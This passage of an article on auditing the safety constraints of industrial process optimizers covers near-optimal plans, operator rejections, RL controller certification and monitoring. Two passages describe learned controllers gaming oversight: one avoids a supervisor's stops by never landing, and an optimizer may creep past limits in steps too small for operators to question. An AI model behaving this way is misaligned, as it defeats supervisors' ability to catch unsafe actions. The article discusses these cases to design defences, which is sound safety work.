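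The permitted loss should be at least as large as the gap found in the first check, so that past practice is among the permitted plans. If the engineers had allowed a loss of only 5%, every plan would have broken the rule, because the best safe plan earns 7% less than the optimum. The experts would have rejected everything without showing where the safe region starts. A larger loss can also reveal limits whose omission is harmless at current prices. At 15%, the highest-temperature plan is (13, 27), which would expose a rule of y ≤ 25.

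Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, describe a toy problem whose only optimal plan scores 1 on a second measure that the model leaves out. Accepting 1% less on the main objective raises that score to 100. They also prove, for power-grid models, that removing constraints can only enlarge the set of near-optimal plans. This is useful for an audit because the experts need to see the plans that a missing constraint lets in. In a small example with two generators, running only the first is optimal in three simplified models of the grid but infeasible in a fuller model that includes power losses in the lines.

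A 1% difference in profit may be within the error of the price forecast. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) points out that near-optimal solutions can differ in objective value by much less than the uncertainty in the problem.

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, applied the method to the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany. They interviewed 16 people, including building managers, students and utility staff, about what mattered to them. The interviews produced 11 measures, such as staff needed, campus land used and truck deliveries per year. For most measures, the researchers grouped the technologies that raised or lowered the measure most, then had the software push the use of each group up and down while keeping costs within 30% of the minimum. Software ranked the resulting 691 plans by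 the priorities that 11 participants stated in a second interview, and no plan ranked first for everyone.

The interviews brought out concerns a modeler might not have guessed. One participant gave no weight to diverse energy sources, because more kinds of equipment would need more staff. But the ranking covers only concerns somebody mentioned, so an audit shouldn't rely on it alone. Operators should also look at some of the plans. Perhaps ten would be enough, since Bergup and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same campus in which people found a large set hard to interpret.

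Most published applications concern energy planning rather than hourly plant operation. *Unveil the Subconscious Optimum* (Schricker, Luka and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to plant operation, as it presents alternative energy systems for industrial sites where the decision criteria are "often elusive".

The engineers can still vary the wrong things. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* observes that modelers must choose what to vary without knowing which trade-offs matter in practice. *ORACLE* (2025) found that existing methods left significant parts of the near-optimal region unexplored on a model of Switzerland's energy system. For convex problems, its method approximates the whole region instead, and *G-ORACLE* (2026) offers a faster way to do this. Neither method can add a variable that the model lacks, such as which tank the crude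 comes from.

### Change the prices, the feed and the equipment

Engineers can look for omissions that are harmless today by simulating other market conditions before they occur. For the column, every possible pair of prices leads to one of five settings (ignoring ties): (0, 0), (20, 0), (20, 20), (10, 30) or (0, 30). Operators could review all five in a few minutes and would object to the last three. If their rule were y ≤ 25, they would object to the last two.

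A real optimizer has too many possible solutions for engineers to review them all. They could start with its solutions at the highest and lowest price of each product and fuel over the past ten years, then add price combinations that planners consider plausible. It makes sense to concentrate on cases where the set of active constraints changes. Skogestad's two columns had only eight regions, each with a different set of active constraints.

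Changing the feed tests whether the model has the right variables. Suppose engineers enter a crude with twice the usual sulfur and the optimizer returns the same furnace temperature. Either the new feed is still within the limit linking sulfur to temperature, or the software has no such limit. The engineers can check the configuration to find out which. This test would have been revealing at Richmond, where the written limit covered only the total sulfur in the feed. If the software has no input for sulfur, a corrosion engineer should decide whether it needs one.

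The engineers should also run the optimizer with the higher equipment limits that a planned upgrade would bring, because an old limit may have made another constraint redundant.

Some of the strange plans from these tests will arise because the model predicts badly outside familiar conditions. The engineers need to know about those too, but adding a constraint for each one would only hide the fault in the model. The tests also depend on reviewers who can recognize a dangerous plan. A plan that slowly shakes the trays loose would look fine to a reviewer who had never heard of that happening.

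### Study what operators reject in advisory mode

In advisory mode, operators see each recommendation under the conditions in which they would carry it out, which often reminds them of things they wouldn't recall in a meeting. The plant should record every rejection with a short reason, as well as any recommendation that operators entered only in part. If the optimizer proposes raising the temperature by 20 degrees and three shifts independently raise it by 15, engineers have a good idea of where the limit is. Comparing accepted and rejected settings can also show how the limit varies with operating conditions. For example, operators might accept more heat at low feed rates but refuse it at high ones.

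This evidence is easy to lose, because a rejection can be as ambiguous as a disagreement between the two controllers in the cooling trials. Operators who reject the same profitable recommendation every day can seem to be resisting new technology. If a manager sets a target for the acceptance rate, operators will accept more recommendations and give fewer reasons for rejecting them.

A low rejection rate is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of recommendations break an unwritten limit and that operators notice a fifth of these. Out of 500 recommendations, five would break the limit and operators would reject one. A manager could easily read that as a 99.8% success rate, even though operators missed four violations.

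*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyzes a more general version of this problem. A supervisor watches a learned controller and can press an emergency stop. Let φ(s, a) be the probability of a stop when the controller takes action a in state s. A policy's stop rate is the average of φ over the states and actions it visits. Pronovost and colleagues ask which policies minimize this rate.

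Which policies avoid being stopped depends on what the supervisor reacts to. If the supervisor stops everything except the single best action in each state, only the best policy avoids being stopped. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, many different policies avoid it, including useless ones. The paper describes the policies with the lowest stop rate as a face of a many-sided solid, in which each point records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. The face is smaller when the supervisor catches more kinds of mistake.

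They demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander. A supervisor stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it no longer needed the supervisor but never landed. Their method also penalizes departures from an earlier controller that already knows something about the task, and the resulting controller landed successfully. The method made little difference when the earlier controller had learned only from the stops.

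The supervisors in these experiments were programs, and the researchers measured success at the task rather than hidden damage. The same reasoning still applies to a plant, where a lack of objections shows only that operators saw no reason to object. The operators at Texas City saw no danger in overfilling the tower.

A supplier can make the problem worse by retraining the optimizer to reduce rejections. The optimizer may learn the operators' limits, or it may learn to raise the temperature in steps too small for anyone to question, and the rejection rate would fall either way. Engineers should therefore study the rejections before retraining and add any limits they find to the list, so that the optimizer doesn't have to infer them from rejections.

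A plant could estimate what share of missing limits its operators would catch by removing some known ones. Engineers would delete ten documented limits from a copy of the optimizer, connect the copy to a training simulator and count how many of the deletions lead operators to object. If six do, and operators have already found three truly missing limits in advisory mode, then roughly five were missing and two remain. The number remaining is probably higher, since operators are likely to know documented limits better than undocumented ones.

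### Test a learned controller before it takes over

Advisory mode covers only the conditions that occur while it lasts. Before a learned controller runs the plant by itself, engineers also need to know how it would perform with noisy sensors or slow valves. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide from simulations whether to approve a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

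The plant first writes a deployment contract. This specifies the conditions the controller must handle and how likely each is, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% by default), the acceptable risk of approving an unsafe controller (10%), and the conventional controller that will run the plant if the new one doesn't pass. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful. The procedure then has five steps:

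1. The software simulates the controller under 50 sets of conditions. It scores each run on how often it broke a limit, how bad the worst cases were and how long recovery took. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.
2. A Gaussian process estimates the score, and the uncertainty in it, for conditions that nobody has simulated. The software uses these estimates to search for the boundary between success and failure. It favors tests where the estimated score is close to 0.8, the uncertainty is high and the contract makes the conditions likely.
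3. A neural network, trained on other controllers, turns the results into a predicted risk.
4. The software adds a margin to the prediction. It sets the margin by checking how badly the network underestimated the risk of about 500 further controllers whose results are known.
5. It approves the controller if the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains. If it abstains, the conventional controller runs the plant.

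If the margin is 2 percentage points, a controller with a predicted risk of 1% passes, one with 8% fails, and one with 4% gets no decision. A margin this small requires a very accurate network. For each unsafe controller in the check, the software measures how far the predicted risk fell short of 100%. The margin can be 2 points only if no more than about a tenth of all the controllers are both unsafe and have a predicted risk below 98%.

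Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. It reached a definite decision on 88.6% of controllers, against 79.8% for that alternative. When the researchers adjusted each method to decide on 85% of controllers, its rate of unsafe approvals was 4.8%, against 7.2% for the closest competitor, which the main comparison leaves out. Without the option to abstain, the method's rate of unsafe approvals rose to 16.4%.

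The guarantee is weaker than these results, because it ensures only that at most 10% of all submitted controllers will be both unsafe and approved. If the procedure approved only 40% of them, a quarter of those approved could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also assumes that the plant's controller is typical of the group used to set the margin, and an engineer who submits the best of many attempts violates that assumption. A controller can also count as safe while failing in up to 5% of runs, and a run that breaks limits 10% of the time could still pass, since this would lower its score by only 0.05.

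Performance also depends on how well the contract matches reality. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%. At a 30% difference, they reached 19.4%, or 9.2% if the researchers kept recalibrating.

Those tests changed the conditions but not the list of limits. DEPLOY-RL cannot find a limit that the contract omits. The list isn't one of the contract's formal parts and enters only through the score. If the engineers score the column on its three written limits, a controller that holds it at (20, 20) through every disturbance would get a perfect score but break the operators' rule in every run. More simulations would only raise the confidence with which the software approves it. On the paper machine, the limits covered the paper's weight and moisture, so a certificate would not cover wear on the bearings. Certification is therefore worth doing only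 after the engineers have used the earlier checks to correct any errors in the list.

### Keep checking once the optimizer is running

After the optimizer takes control, the plant's computers can flag whenever it moves the plant outside the past operating envelope. They should compare whole combinations of settings and feed conditions, for the reasons in the previous section. The threshold is a compromise between missing real departures and raising false alarms. If engineers set it so that 1% of past hours would have crossed it, an hourly check will produce about 88 flags a year even if nothing has changed, which is few enough for someone to look at each one.

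An optimizer can also do harm by spending far more time in conditions that used to be rare, as in the example of the trays, and flagging each unusual hour isn't enough to catch this. A monthly comparison of how long the column spends in each range would make the change obvious. Engineers should make both comparisons against a fixed record from before the optimizer took over, because a reference updated with newer data would drift along with the plant.

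Monitoring for damage can reveal limits that nobody knew, but only after some damage has happened. The plant needs measurements from before the switch to a new optimizer to compare with later ones. In the earlier example, a pipe's thinning rose from 0.1 mm to 0.4 mm a year after the switch. If thickness readings are accurate to about 0.2 mm, the extra loss of 0.15 mm after six months could be measurement error. After a year the extra loss is 0.3 mm, large enough to notice, and the pipe still has several years left. Inspectors who waited five years would find that the pipe had lost 2 mm of the 3 mm it could safely lose.

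Inspectors also have to measure in the right places, which Chevron did not do at Richmond. If the optimizer's records show that it has raised the temperature in one line more than in any other, the inspectors should probably start with that line. Other signs may appear sooner than thinning, such as a growing pressure drop across the trays or a furnace that needs more fuel for the same heat.

Each management-of-change review should reopen the list of constraints. The reviewers would ask which limits the change affects and whether the old equipment had been preventing a problem that now needs its own limit. When Chevron retired the equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, it should have added a limit on the pipe downstream. Engineers would then repeat the gain and price checks, which should take much less work the second time. An update to the optimizer should trigger the same review, because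 a better solver can start breaking a limit that a weaker one never reached.

Gradual changes need a different trigger, since a slow rise in sulfur may never prompt a management-of-change review. The plant could record the range of feeds and prices that the last audit covered and repeat the audit when either moves outside that range.

### What official guidance asks for

Nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide to AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guide deals mainly with machine learning and language models, but the agencies note that plants may also apply it to older kinds of automation.

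Several of CISA's recommendations would support an audit. Operators should set safe operating bounds, keep a record of a known good state, log the AI system's inputs and outputs so that they can trace its decisions, and set thresholds for returning to conventional control. They can put an advisory system's recommendations through their existing change-management process. CISA also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", which is compatible with letting them suggest limits for people to consider.

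The guidance comes closest to addressing missing limits in a passage on training data, which warns that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture and that operators' expertise is necessary. The guidance doesn't describe how to check whether a safe operating limit is missing, so a plant could follow all of it and still have an incomplete list of limits.

The document also states that it imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary. The American process safety rule is binding, and arguably a hazard study of a plant run by an optimizer should consider what the optimizer will do. But the rule doesn't explicitly require anyone to check an optimizer's constraints, so for now a plant that wants this audit will have to assign the work itself.

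| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare proposed and past settings | Past settings, prices and limits, and operators who remember them | Limits that operators gave up profit to respect | Limits that were inactive at past prices |
| Generate near-optimal plans | A working model and a few hours of experts' time | Limits that experts recognize when they see a plan break them | Limits on variables outside the model |
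| Change prices, feeds and equipment | Plausible scenarios and the same experts | Omissions that are harmless today | Scenarios nobody thought of, and damage nobody recognizes |
| Study rejected recommendations | A period in advisory mode and honest reasons | Limits that operators remember only in context | Anything operators accept by mistake |
| Certify a learned controller | A good simulator and a complete contract | Failures to keep listed limits under stress | Every limit the contract omits |
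| Flag unusual operation | A fixed record of past operation and its conditions | New combinations, and more time in rare ones | Changes in circumstances that nobody records |
| Watch for slow damage | Measurements from before the switch, in the right places | Limits that nobody knew | Sudden failures, and damage where nobody measures |
| Reopen the list after changes | A link to management of change, and a trigger for gradual changes | Limits created by new feeds, equipment or software | Changes that nobody reports |
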